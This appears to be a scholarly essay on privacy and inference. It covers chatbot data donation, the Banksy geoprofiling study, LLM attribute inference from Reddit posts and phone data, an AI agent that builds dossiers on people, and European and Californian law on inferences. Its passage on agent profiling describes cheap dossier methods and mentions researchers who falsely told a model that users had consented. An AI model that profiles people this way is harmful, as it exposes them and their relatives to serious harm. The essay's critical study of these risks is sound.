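Dash and colleagues collected their data through donation, without OpenAI's cooperation. The GDPR gives people the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In data donation, participants request this copy and choose what to share with researchers, who can also ask them questions directly. Dash's participants gave explicit consent, and the researchers promised to delete the data within three years of finishing the study. CDT's *Grounding AI Policy* (2024) had urged AI companies to make such donations easier, for example by adding a button for sharing chats with researchers.

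When people donate their conversations, outside researchers can read them and check their own labels, which Clio does not allow. They can also compare the conversations with independent evidence, such as a clinical assessment, instead of inferring both a person's mood and its supposed effects from the same chat. But donors may be unusual. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 900 German Facebook users in which about 80% were willing to donate but only a third of those managed to, or roughly 27% of the total. In Voncken's (2025) Delft thesis on ChatGPT use, 24 of 93 survey respondents donated, or about 26%.

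A low response rate biases the results only if the decision to donate chat histories is related to what the researchers want to measure. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users discuss their mental health with a chatbot, and 15% of those 100 donate, compared with 30% of the other 900. The researchers receive 15 histories with such conversations and 270 without, and conclude that about 5% of users have them, when the true share is 10%. Recruiting more people in the same way would not correct this error.

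Donors can also leave things out. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) used transcripts that users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI had chosen to share. The researchers removed role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and conversations that were too short, which left 145 of the 553 transcripts. Such a collection is useful for studying how the chatbots respond to people in distress, but it cannot show how often such exchanges happen.

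The donor's consent does not cover everyone mentioned in the file. A conversation about a divorce, for example, contains information about the other spouse. Some tools reduce this problem by processing the file on the donor's computer. One such tool, Dona, sends researchers only details such as the time and length of messages, so they can study who writes more often but not what anyone meant. Zhao and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should collect the least intrusive data that can answer their question.

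As with myPersonality, donated data can support inferences about people who donated nothing. Dash and colleagues used notes from five randomly chosen participants to train models to imitate ChatGPT's memory. The models then wrote similar notes from the other participants' messages.

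## Language models that profile people from scattered data

The studies of chatbot users relied on records that a company held or that users handed over. An outsider without these records can still profile someone by combining public facts. Hauge, Stevenson and colleagues (2016) did this largely by hand in *Tagging Banksy* to check a newspaper's claim about who Banksy was.

They listed 192 Banksy artworks in London and Bristol, visited the sites and found precise locations for 140. Their software grouped nearby artworks, treated each group as having one source, such as the artist's home, and calculated how likely that source was to be at each point on the map. They then looked up seven places linked to the man the newspaper had named, including his old school. They gave each place a hit score, which is the share of the map someone would have to search before reaching it, starting with the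 most likely points. Four of the seven scored below 10%, whereas a place chosen at random would score 50% on average.

The best score, 0.7%, was for the London flat of a woman the man later married. Another of her flats scored 3.8%, and his own London address scored 37.5%, not much better than chance. Even 0.7% of the London map covers almost three square kilometres, where tens of thousands of people could live. The researchers also did not compare the man with anyone else. One of them had planned to evaluate ten suspects without naming any, but decided that there was "only one serious suspect", according to The Independent's *Banksy*. Hauge and colleagues conceded that it was hard to say anything conclusive without other suspects. *Hijacking Banksy* argues that the study's methods were too flawed to support an identification, that printing a name was therefore ethically problematic, and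 that the likely purpose was to attract attention.

The researchers used only public data and left out exact addresses to protect the family's privacy. They did print the man's name, his wife's name and the neighbourhoods where both had lived. Anyone could have looked up each of these facts, but few people would have taken the time to combine them with 140 map coordinates.

### Personal details in Reddit posts

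Language models can do some of this profiling in seconds. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) ran the first large test of how well models infer personal details from ordinary posts. They used nine models to infer eight attributes, such as age, income, location and relationship status, from 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users. In one example, a user complained about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work. GPT-4 inferred that the user lived in Melbourne, where drivers often have to make this unusual manoeuvre.

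The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its first three guesses included the right answer 95% of the time. Staab and colleagues estimated that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers and were 240 times faster. Commercial anonymisation tools didn't stop the models from inferring traits, because they removed obvious details but left clues such as regional slang.

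A guess counted as right if it matched what the researchers had concluded from the same profiles. The researchers could also see which forums the comments came from and search the web in hard cases, but they did not ask the users. They recorded 1,184 attributes out of a possible 4,160, so the test leaves out almost three quarters of what the models might have guessed. The test is good evidence that a model can pick up clues about as well as a careful reader, but weaker evidence of how often it would be right about a random Reddit user.

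A list of attributes can also be enough to identify someone. Staab and colleagues cite an estimate that location, gender and date of birth single out half of all Americans. CyberScoop reports that in a 2026 study co-written by Daniel Paleka, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, a model correctly re-identified 9 of 125 people in a set of profiles supplied by Anthropic. Although someone looking for one particular person in that set would probably have failed, a company that published it believing it was anonymous would have exposed nine people.

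### What an app can infer from a phone

Phones contain more private material than most forum posts, and many apps can read some of it because the owner gave them permission. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) describes an app that Radway, Robert and colleagues built to find out what language models could infer from this material. With approval from their university's ethics board, they paid 465 American adults $15 each to install it. The app could collect up to 5,000 contacts, up to 5,000 calendar events and reminders, the phone's current location, and ten photos that seemed likely to be revealing. Two freely available models analysed the data in about three minutes, and the app showed each participant five inferences.

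Many of the inferences were about where people lived or how much money they had, but 8.5% were about medical conditions. One correctly stated that a participant had ADHD and named the medication. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences as accurate, 16.7% as somewhat accurate, 13.1% as somewhat inaccurate, and 17.8% as extremely inaccurate. A third of the errors were about income, partly because the models treated people in rich areas as rich.

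Radway and colleagues compare these results with an earlier study in which large data brokers were right only 24.4% of the time about people's gender and age group. This comparison unfairly favors the models, because the brokers had to answer the same question about everybody, whereas the models chose which five claims to make about each person and were instructed to prefer claims likely to be accurate. Almost a quarter of the inferences were about the user "or someone close to them", which is easier to get right. Others would be true of much of the population. If participants had also rated inferences about a stranger, the researchers could have estimated how many were right by chance.

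On the other hand, the app used only ten photos and had little computing power. Radway and colleagues therefore call their accuracy figures a lower bound on what a large company could achieve. That is plausible, though they didn't test it.

Participants were comfortable with 66% of the accurate inferences but only 27% of the extremely inaccurate ones. Many accurate inferences were obvious or already on LinkedIn, while false ones could cause trouble. One participant, whom the models wrongly inferred to be well off, didn't want the tax authorities or a burglar to make the same mistake.

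After seeing the inferences, participants were less comfortable giving apps access to all four kinds of data. Comfort fell most for photos and least for contacts, which people had already been reluctant to share. About 52% said they would change how they granted permissions, and 28% said they would not. They answered immediately after the experience and may have said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The study did not measure which permissions they granted later. Radway and colleagues recommend that when an app asks for access, phones warn people what it could infer from their data.

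### AI agents and professional investigators

In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that profiled people without access to their devices, whereas Radway's app needed the owner's permission to read the phone. The agent started with a name and enough information to rule out namesakes, searched sources that anyone can query online, checked its guesses against each other and wrote a dossier. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the study, lists social media, public registers and commercial databases among the sources.

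Three professional investigators and the agent answered 88 questions about the families, relationships and homes of seven volunteers. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services, and spent about four hours on each investigation.

| | Investigators | Agent, small budget | Agent, larger budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of an investigation | $284 | $16 | $70 |
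| Questions answered correctly | 55% | About 55% | 78% |
| Cost per correct answer | About $41 | About $2.30 | About $7 |

Paleka and colleagues got their headline figure, that the agent was 18 times cheaper, by dividing $284 by $16. The last row of the table is based on the assumption that each investigation covered one volunteer and an average of 12 or 13 questions. On that assumption, the extra correct answers that the agent found with the larger budget cost about $19 each. The harder questions were therefore more expensive, but still cost less than half the investigators' average. The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

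Seven people is a small sample, and a few unusually visible people could change the result a lot. The rules also put the investigators at a disadvantage, since they couldn't interview witnesses or visit places. The test therefore shows that the agent is much cheaper for online research, which is only part of an investigator's job.

In a larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, of whom 89 read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire. Antipov reports that the average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Volunteers rated the dossiers' accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings, and 27% thought the information could do serious harm. The median volunteer also estimated that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable, which would cost about $2,200 at the investigators'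 average rate of $72 an hour. However, most people have no experience estimating how long an investigation takes.

Almost 97% of these volunteers found at least one error. In a closer check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the claims were false, and another 2% were impossible to settle. These figures are compatible because a dossier contains so many claims. If each has a 3% chance of being false, independently of the others, a dossier with *n* claims contains at least one false claim with probability

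1 − 0.97ⁿ

Of the 115 claims, 97% were correct, but a reader who didn't know the person would have no easy way to tell which three or four were wrong. In one dossier, the agent found a Facebook page for the family cat and identified the cat as the volunteer's sister. Another dossier wrongly accused a volunteer of exaggerating their achievements. According to a Chinese report, 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), 13% of the errors assessed could have caused major harm.

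The volunteers could judge claims about their own lives much better than Staab's researchers could judge claims about strangers on Reddit. But they may not have known whether every claim about their relatives was true, and they may have been reluctant to confirm embarrassing claims. About 50 of the 140 did not complete the questionnaire. Some may have found the dossier too dull to finish and others too upsetting, so it is hard to say which way their absence biases the ratings. People who agree to let an AI investigate them may also have less to hide than most.

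### Practical obscurity

Paleka and colleagues say the agent weakens "practical obscurity", a US legal term for the protection people have when facts about them are public but difficult to find and combine. Combining them takes most of the effort, since 100 facts about someone spread across different websites form 4,950 pairs that might be significant together. One volunteer's dossier contained the dates of two relationships. Either set of dates would have been harmless alone, but they overlapped, and the volunteer confirmed that this revealed an infidelity they had thought was well hidden.

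Some courts have recognised this kind of protection. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ordered Google to remove a 1998 newspaper notice about a man's debt from its search results, even though the notice was public. US courts have used the mosaic theory to treat long-term tracking of someone's movements as a Fourth Amendment search, although anyone could have seen the person on a given day.

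The security expert Bruce Schneier made a related argument in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (2023), before AI agents could carry out such investigations. He distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which reveals what they say. The internet made surveillance cheap, but spying still needed human labour, and Schneier expected AI to change that. Combining public facts had also needed human labour.

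Practical obscurity was never complete, since data brokers already sold consumer profiles and anyone with enough money could hire a detective. It mainly protected people who were not worth the expense of investigating. Investigating 1,000 job applicants would cost an employer about $284,000 at the investigators' prices and $16,000 at the agent's. Many employers who would never consider paying the higher price might consider the lower one.

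Metcalf and Crawford pointed out in 2016 that the familiar rules of research ethics worked partly because cost, technology and the original context limited what researchers could do with data. The Common Rule exempts public data whether or not these limits still apply. A forum post from 2012 is still public, but its author could reasonably assume at the time that nobody would compare it with everything else they had ever written.

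Cheap investigations could also help a tenant check a landlord who asks for a large deposit, or a journalist find out who owns a company. But people who want to hide from them have few good options. According to 爱范儿, the researchers planted false information online about one volunteer, including an invented girlfriend. The agent detected what seemed to be a deliberate false trail, and the invented girlfriend raised the cost of the investigation by only 5%. This was a single trial with mild deceptions, but few people would do even that much to protect their privacy.

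### Relatives, partners and contacts

People also can't control what others post about them. One volunteer did not expect the agent to identify their father, an army colonel, because neither of them had publicly mentioned that they were related. One dossier described how a volunteer's father had disappeared, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know. Antipov mentions another that included information about a relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteers had agreed to take part, but their relatives and partners had not.

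The phone study raises the same problem on a larger scale. Radway and colleagues found that 9.6% of the inferences were about a relative or a relationship and 2.2% were about a child. Their app required access to at least 30 contacts per participant, so it must have processed at least 13,950 contact entries, though some people may have appeared more than once. The researchers sent the model only each contact's name, area code and organisation, and deleted the raw data. They point out that sharing a phone's data affects the owner's social circle, but their ethics statement has no separate entry for the people whose details were in participants' phones. It lists the affected groups as participants, smartphone users in general, developers, and researchers and regulators.

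About 12% of the model's errors were true of someone other than the participant. For example, the model inferred that one participant had a moderately high income, and the participant explained that this described their husband. The study counted this as an error, even though the inference was correct about the husband.

The Common Rule might cover some of these people, because someone can be a human subject without supplying the information. An ethics board could count a participant's husband as a subject and decide whether the researchers need his consent. Asking for it is often impractical, because researchers cannot know in advance which relatives will appear in a dossier. The request could also reveal private information, as when a letter asking a partner for permission to publish the dates of a relationship exposes an affair. Boards can waive consent when the risk is low, but the risk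 is hard to judge before anyone knows what the agent will find.

### Profiles without a study

The three research teams that tested language models at least had to consider such questions. Staab and colleagues did not outsource the reading of Reddit profiles or publish the profiles, but they released their code and prompts. Researchers were more cautious by 2026. Radway's team withheld its prompts, and 爱范儿 reports that Paleka and colleagues obtained ethics approval and informed consent and did not release their agent.

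Suppose a landlord asks someone else's language-model agent for a profile of a prospective tenant. The landlord wants to know about one person, so this is not research under the Common Rule, and no federal agency is paying for it, so no ethics board would review a plan. The agent gathers facts as it goes, so there is also no dataset for a board to examine or a researcher to anonymise, and a profile without a name would be useless to the landlord. Laws on discrimination, stalking or data protection may forbid some of what the landlord does, but the tenant would have to find out that the profile exists before relying on them.

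The Banksy study was easier to challenge than the tenant's profile would be, because it had named authors, a university and a journal. The artist's lawyers knew whom to contact, although according to The Independent they only delayed publication briefly and did not change the research. The tenant might not even know whom to complain to. If the profile contained a false claim, like those almost every volunteer found, the landlord might choose another applicant.

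The company that provides the AI model is one of the few parties that could stop the landlord's request. Paleka and colleagues want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as a serious form of misuse and to test before release whether models can carry them out, as they do for cyberattacks. Of the volunteers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought they should usually help. Radway and colleagues also want AI providers' rules to explicitly prohibit privacy-invasive inferences.

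Such rules would probably stop some casual users, but a model cannot easily check why someone wants a profile. The researchers in the Zurich experiment on Reddit falsely told their model that the Reddit users had consented. Radway's team ran freely available models on its university's computers, where no provider could refuse. Governments can do the same. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, an investigation by the British campaign group Privacy International, concludes that intelligence agencies appear to be using AI to analyse vast amounts of public and private data, almost entirely in secret, and that the UK exempts its agencies from many of the existing rules.

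## The proposed right to reasonable inferences

A landlord's AI agent could profile a tenant using only facts the tenant had published. If the landlord is allowed to know each fact, it is not obvious that drawing inferences from them wrongs the tenant. Philosophers disagree about whether it does, and European judges have had to decide how far the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers inferences as well as data.

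### Can an inference violate privacy?

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the Inference Principle. If an agent "obtains some information legitimately", the agent "can make any inference she wants based on the information" and do so "without violating anyone's right to privacy". In one example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom concludes that Smith's kidneys don't work properly. Smith didn't realise that dialysis implies this and would have preferred Tom not to know.

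Mainz thinks Tom has done nothing wrong, because every step was legitimate. Smith chose to mention the dialysis, and Tom learned the medical fact from a textbook and logically inferred the rest from those two facts. Mainz compares this to Robert Nozick's theory of justice, in which a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. He also relies on Judith Jarvis Thomson, who held that people can violate someone's privacy by looking or listening, but not just by knowing something.

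Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson took the opposite view in 2019. They argue that people give up their right to privacy over a fact only if they intend to make it public, just as a driver who absent-mindedly leaves the keys in a car has not given the car away. In their main example, an actress called Annabel posts her DNA online to encourage others to donate theirs to research. She doesn't know that it reveals a rare genetic disorder to a specialist. A researcher works out that she has the disorder and tells the newspapers. Rumbold and Wilson think that he violates her privacy by publishing it, and that even working it out infringes her right if he knows she wants to keep it secret.

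The two views differ on whether the imaginary online shop may score its customers for diabetes. On Mainz's view it may, because the shop has to know what it sold, and volunteers told it about their own illness in a survey. On Rumbold and Wilson's view it may not, because a customer who buys groceries doesn't intend to disclose an illness, and the shop almost certainly knows that most people consider their health private.

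Mainz's best argument against Rumbold and Wilson is that their view asks too much of ordinary people. Suppose Tim knows that owners of a certain pickup truck usually vote Republican, and that he won't be able to help inferring his neighbour's politics if he finds out what the neighbour drives. If the neighbour wants to keep his politics private, Tim would have to look away from the driveway, or cover his ears when the neighbour talks about the truck. Rumbold and Wilson excuse people who cannot help making an inference, but that exception wouldn't cover Tim, because he could avoid the inference by taking these steps.

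This objection is strong against a duty on neighbours but much weaker against one on shops. The shop's analysts can reach a diagnosis only by collecting survey answers, training a model and running it on 100,000 customers, and they could easily not do so. Mainz argues that it makes no difference whether a mind or a computer draws the conclusion, as long as every step is legitimate, but the two sides disagree about whether the last step is legitimate. Lauritz Munch, whom Mainz cites, sees no good reason to treat a statistical inference differently from an X-ray device that reveals the same fact. Most customers would object if the shop scanned them for diabetes at the door. Mainz can answer that customers handed over their purchase records but never agreed to a scan. That answer works only if agreeing to share the records also covers whatever the shop can learn from them.

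Mainz's position leaves room for regulation. He assumes that the inference is correct, but about two thirds of the customers the shop's model flags don't have diabetes. He also accepts that it can be wrong to use an inference even if it wasn't wrong to make it. He concludes that privacy law should probably not cover inferences from legitimately obtained information. A legislator who agreed could still stop an insurer from raising premiums based on a bad guess, because that is unfair whether or not it invades anyone's privacy.

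### Control over data but not over conclusions

*A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2019) proposes one such law. It argues that European law gives people reasonable control over the data that go into an analysis but little control over the inferences drawn from them. People can get a copy of their data, correct errors, ask for deletion and object to some uses. These rights are weaker for inferences, which Wachter and Mittelstadt call "economy class" personal data. For example, the right to take data to another company does not cover a profile the first company has inferred, and a company can often resist an access request by citing trade secrets.

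Even a full account of the inputs may not help much. A bank can tell a rejected applicant that it looked at income, bank records and postcode, but the decision depended on the conclusion that the applicant is an unreliable borrower, which nobody can prove or disprove at the time. The GDPR lets people contest some fully automated decisions, but Wachter and Mittelstadt fear that this right will be "an empty shell", because a challenge succeeds only if the company has broken a rule, and outside areas such as discrimination few rules define what makes a conclusion acceptable.

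Data protection law also applies only to data about identifiable people. A company can build a model from anonymised records and later apply it to somebody else, who has no control over those records. Sometimes the company doesn't need to know who the customer is. Wachter and Mittelstadt cite a shopping trolley that recommends products based on its contents and how fast the customer is pushing it.

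"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" proposes a right that would apply only to "high-risk" inferences. An inference is high-risk if it invades privacy or damages someone's reputation, or is likely to do so later. It is also high-risk if it is hard to verify, because it is a prediction or an opinion, and is used for an important decision. An important decision is one with "legal or similarly significant effects", a phrase from the GDPR. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those a machine makes alone, but the proposed right would also cover those made by a person, such as a loan officer who reads a score and then decides. The paper considers requiring an inference to meet both conditions for being high-risk, but concludes that this would probably exclude too much.

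### A credit score from browsing data

Suppose a lender wants to use the websites applicants visit to predict who will fail to repay a loan. This inference is high-risk on both grounds, since browsing records are intimate and nobody can check the prediction when the lender makes its decision. The lender would have to justify the score in three respects before using it widely. It could experiment first, because Wachter and Mittelstadt don't want to prevent companies from developing new methods.

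The lender would first have to explain why browsing data are an acceptable basis for the score. The records may show that an applicant has been reading about cancer or looking for a mosque. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the harm to privacy to be in proportion to the benefit, and they don't think companies should judge this alone. Browsing data could help the lender serve young people and recent immigrants who have no credit history, but that benefit doesn't justify collecting the data of people whose repayment records are already available.

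The lender would also have to show that the inference is relevant to lending. Visits to payday loan sites are obviously related to debt. Browsing at 3 a.m. might also predict default, but applicants could not guess that it mattered, and it might mainly identify night-shift workers. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require companies to disclose such counterintuitive connections, along with any data that stand in for sensitive traits, as a postcode can for ethnicity.

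Finally, the lender would have to show that its data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable. Suppose 5% of all applicants would default, compared with 17% of those the model flags. The score may separate good risks from bad well enough to make money, but, as with the diabetes score, most of the people it flags are flagged wrongly. Wachter and Mittelstadt require evidence of reliability but set no threshold, so a regulator would still have to decide whether this score is reliable enough.

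Such rules have a precedent in a German law on credit scoring, which took effect in 2010 and is no longer in force. The law required scientifically sound methods and relevant data, banned scores based solely on a person's address, and required lenders to tell people if they used the address at all.

An applicant who thought the score was unreasonable could then challenge it. If the lender had inferred that she rents her home, she could prove that she owns it, and the lender should correct the record. She could not prove that she will repay a loan over the next five years, but she could argue that the evidence behind the score is irrelevant or incomplete. For example, the model might have lowered her score because she often visits a debt advice forum, when she goes there as a volunteer adviser.

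The lender could hear the applicant's challenge and still refuse the loan. Wachter and Mittelstadt want the challenge to start a dialogue but leave the decision with the company. The challenge would therefore be fairly weak on its own, and most of the protection would have to come from the duty to justify the score in advance. For that duty to be effective, a regulator would need the power to reject a bad justification.

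### The European rulings

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had decided two relevant cases before Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed the right. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the documents in which officials had analysed their cases. The court held that the facts about an applicant in such a document, such as name, religion and nationality, were personal data, but the legal analysis was not. By analogy, a lender would have to show applicants what it knew about them but not its reasoning.

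In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The court held that both his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. Because an examiner's comment is an opinion about the candidate, the ruling made it hard to maintain that inferences can never be personal data. But Nowak could use his right to correct data only for problems such as missing pages, not to improve his answers or dispute the marking. Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that this limit made sense in both cases, because residence decisions and exams have their own appeals. Customers often have no way to appeal a company's private assessment of them.

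Later rulings extended protection to data from which somebody could infer a sensitive trait. In case C-184/20, the CJEU (2022) considered a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required online publication of the interests declared by certain officials and heads of publicly funded bodies. A declaration could name the person's partner, and that name is often enough to infer the person's sexual orientation. According to Inside Privacy, the court held that the GDPR's strict rules on special category data apply to any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information concerning a natural person".

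It was still unclear whether the rules applied to a company that had no interest in the sensitive trait. Wachter and Mittelstadt described a German commentator's example of a pizzeria that delivers to a drug treatment centre. He argued that its delivery records would count as health data only if the pizzeria intended to infer something about its customers' health. Some commentators also thought that the data had to indicate the trait reliably. Wachter and Mittelstadt objected to both conditions. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity in a decision without anyone intending it, and a false belief that someone is ill can do as much damage as a true one.

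The court rejected both conditions in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), a case about Facebook linking people's accounts to their visits to other websites and apps. It held that when those visits reveal information in a sensitive category, the strict rules apply whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was looking for it. In 2024 the court treated orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data, even when the medicines didn't require a prescription and the buyer might have wanted them for someone else.

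Under these rulings, the lender would need explicit consent or another of the GDPR's narrow exceptions before it could use its browsing records, which very likely include visits to pages about illness, religion or sex. The online shop's position is less certain. If groceries can reveal diabetes, its whole sales log might count as health data, and so might every other supermarket's. Wachter and Mittelstadt had warned that almost any data can become sensitive once somebody finds a way to infer a sensitive trait from them. They therefore thought the distinction between sensitive and other data was a poor basis for deciding how much protection to give.

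### A refused phone contract

The ruling closest to the proposed right is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a bad risk. When she asked why, the agency told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also suggested her credit standing was very good.

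The court held that people in her position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated process worked and why it produced its result. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied in terms an ordinary person can understand. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result, for example that the agency would have given them a good score if they had lived at the same address for two more years.

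This goes well beyond *YS*, in which the applicants could not see the official's reasoning. But the right to an explanation applies to automated decisions with significant effects, so it doesn't cover every score that a company keeps. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. An agency therefore can't avoid the rule by leaving the final refusal to somebody else.

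| Part of the proposal | What the rulings supply |
|---|---|
| Treat inferences as personal data | Mostly. An opinion about an identifiable person can count, though *YS* excludes legal analysis |
| Protect people from sensitive inferences | A lot. The strict rules also cover data that could reveal a sensitive trait |
| Explain the result | Yes, for automated decisions with significant effects |
| Justify the source, relevance and reliability in advance | Very little. Companies must have a lawful basis for using the data, but no ruling requires them to show that each high-risk inference is reasonable |
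| Challenge the inference itself | Partly. People can contest an automated decision, but the rulings set no standard for a reasonable inference |

The rulings therefore give people much of what they need to discover and understand an inference, but do little to stop a company from making a bad one. Amendments to the GDPR may change some of this. The Austrian case also shows how slow the existing remedies can be. A court first ruled in the woman's favour in October 2019, but the agency gave her no further information, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and she had to sue again. More than five years after the first ruling, the CJEU sent the case back to Vienna with instructions on how to decide it.

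### California's rule

California settled by statute whether inferences can count as personal information, which European judges had to work out case by case. The California Consumer Privacy Act, in force since 2020, covers inferences that a business draws to create a profile of someone's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, intelligence and so on. In 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, gave the opinion that consumers who ask what a business knows about them are entitled to see the inferences it has made itself, even if it used only public records, which the Act otherwise mostly leaves out.

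If the online shop was large enough for the Act to apply, a customer could therefore ask for her diabetes score and ask the shop to correct it. But the right to deletion covers information that a business collected from the consumer, which doesn't clearly include what the business inferred. The Act also lets people limit some uses of sensitive information, but only if the business handles it to infer characteristics about them. The CJEU rejected that kind of condition in the Meta case.

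Regulations that California approved in 2025 add a right to information about the logic of automated technology that businesses use for significant decisions. Businesses must comply by January 2027. Like the European rulings, California's law does more to help people find out what has been inferred about them than to assess those inferences. It also leaves much of credit reporting to federal law, so it would help the loan applicant less than the shop's customer.

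### Objections

A credit score is an opinion about somebody, and people are generally free to form and share opinions. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated creating and spreading information as speech when it struck down Vermont's restrictions on using pharmacy records to market drugs to doctors. Wachter and Mittelstadt themselves quote Judge Richard Posner's point that if people may misrepresent their character, others have a legitimate interest in learning the truth. For example, a lender has good reason to look for debts that an applicant is hiding.

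Wachter and Mittelstadt accept that the right they propose would have to be balanced against free expression and the freedom to run a business. They can reply that requiring someone to justify a conclusion doesn't forbid them from reaching it, and that discrimination law already limits the reasons for which a lender may refuse a loan. This reply works well for important decisions but is less convincing for inferences that only damage someone's reputation, because regulating those comes close to regulating what people may say about each other. The GDPR has exemptions for journalism, and the new right would need them too.

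Companies also object that explaining a score would reveal their trade secrets. EU law defines these so broadly that they may include customers' shopping histories and forecasts of how long customers will live. If every such objection succeeded, the right would be useless. In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled out a provision that generally denied people access to information when disclosure would compromise a trade secret. Instead, a company that claims secrecy must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a good solution in principle, but the regulator has to understand the model and have time to examine it.

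It is harder to say what makes an inference reasonable. In the study of Facebook Likes, liking "Curly Fries" predicted intelligence. An employer who hired people on that basis would be relying on a real correlation that has no obvious explanation. Wachter and Mittelstadt would require the employer to justify using it, but a regulator who simply prefers intuitive evidence could encourage companies to use neighbourhoods or surnames, which seem to make sense partly because of prejudice. Wachter and Mittelstadt recommend different standards for different industries. That seems right, because a legislator can write a specific rule, like Germany's ban on scores based solely on addresses, without first defining reasonableness in general.

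Checking an inference may also require more personal data than making it. A customer whom the shop wrongly labels diabetic could send it her medical records, but she would give up more privacy to correct a guess she never wanted. She would do better to argue that a shop should not infer illnesses at all, which the proposed right would allow. In the Austrian case, a court-appointed expert thought that the woman could verify her score only by comparing it with a list of scores from the six months before and after it. Because that list would include other people's data, the CJEU again left a regulator or court to decide what she may see.

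Existing data can't show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, because the lender sees repayments only from the people it accepts. Its evidence that its predictions are reliable therefore leaves out many of the people its mistakes hurt most. The lender could test its predictions by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject and seeing how many repay. This would cost money, but a lender that wants to use browsing data to refuse thousands of applicants should be able to afford it.

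### Claims about populations

The proposed right would protect people from conclusions about themselves. When a company applies a model to someone, the result is that person's data, but the model is not. Wachter and Mittelstadt compare this to a doctor recording that a patient is 166 centimetres tall. The height is her personal data, but that doesn't give her a right to change the metric system. Similarly, if an applicant gets her score corrected, the formula stays the same for everyone else.

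The GDPR is also more lenient towards statistics than towards profiles. It lets member states restrict several of people's rights over data used for statistical purposes, provided the results are not used for decisions about particular people. Lawyers disagree about whether this exemption covers commercial research. Wachter and Mittelstadt want better ways to challenge models built from other people's data, but only once a model is applied to an individual.

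A study that found higher default rates among visitors to debt advice forums could harm those visitors as a group, but none of them could use the right to challenge it unless a company applied the finding to them. The economist who reports that people living alone buy more on impulse would not have to justify the finding to anyone who lives alone, even if landlords began to think worse of tenants who live alone.

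## Legal attempts to decide which data analysis counts as research

In the United States, calling an analysis "research" can bring duties such as ethics review and informed consent, so companies have an incentive to call it "product improvement" instead. In the EU, they have an incentive to call product improvement "research", because the GDPR applies to personal data whatever a company does with them but relaxes some of its rules for scientific research.

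Suppose the imaginary online shop is in Europe and wants to study purchase records it collected to deliver orders. The GDPR would normally require it to check that the new purpose is compatible with the original one, but presumes compatibility if the new purpose is scientific research. In that case, the shop may also keep the records for longer than deliveries require. When a customer asks it to delete her records, it may refuse if deletion would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. If it asks customers for consent, it may ask them to consent to a whole area of research rather than a single study.

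The shop would still need a lawful basis for the study, though it could often rely on the one it already had. It would also need safeguards, such as removing names whenever the study didn't need them. The strict rules on special category data would still apply. A study of which customers have diabetes would need their explicit consent, unless a law allowed it or the customers had obviously made the information public themselves.

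### The regulators' six factors

The GDPR does not define scientific research, but one of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, calls for a broad interpretation that includes technological development and privately funded research. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Mission without definition no more?*, EU law has treated research as a special case for over 30 years with little formal definition. Courts have had to decide what qualifies. In 2024 a Hamburg court ruled that LAION, a German non-profit, had carried out scientific research under German copyright law when it compiled a dataset of links to billions of captioned images, which developers use to train AI. Although companies could use the dataset too, the court found that the work qualified because the dataset could lead to later discoveries and LAION gave it away.

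The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, has proposed a six-factor test in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), which it adopted for public consultation on April 15. If a study meets all six factors, regulators can presume that it is scientific research. If it misses some, the organisation has to show why the study should still count. Meeting more factors strengthens its case, but the board sets no minimum number.

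One of the board's examples closely resembles the imaginary shop. A retailer analyses its online sales to learn what kinds of customers it has, what they buy and how often they come back, and uses the answers in its marketing. The board concludes that this is not scientific research because marketing staff do the work, nobody independent reviews it, and the retailer keeps the results to itself. The aim is also purely commercial, and the findings are unlikely to add to science.

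However, a study with a commercial motive can still count as research. In another example, a drug company's trial of a treatment for a rare disease counts because the company hires qualified researchers, who follow a plan reviewed by an ethics committee and publish their findings. A start-up's study of bias in generative AI also counts, after the start-up partners with a university, passes the university's ethics review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper.

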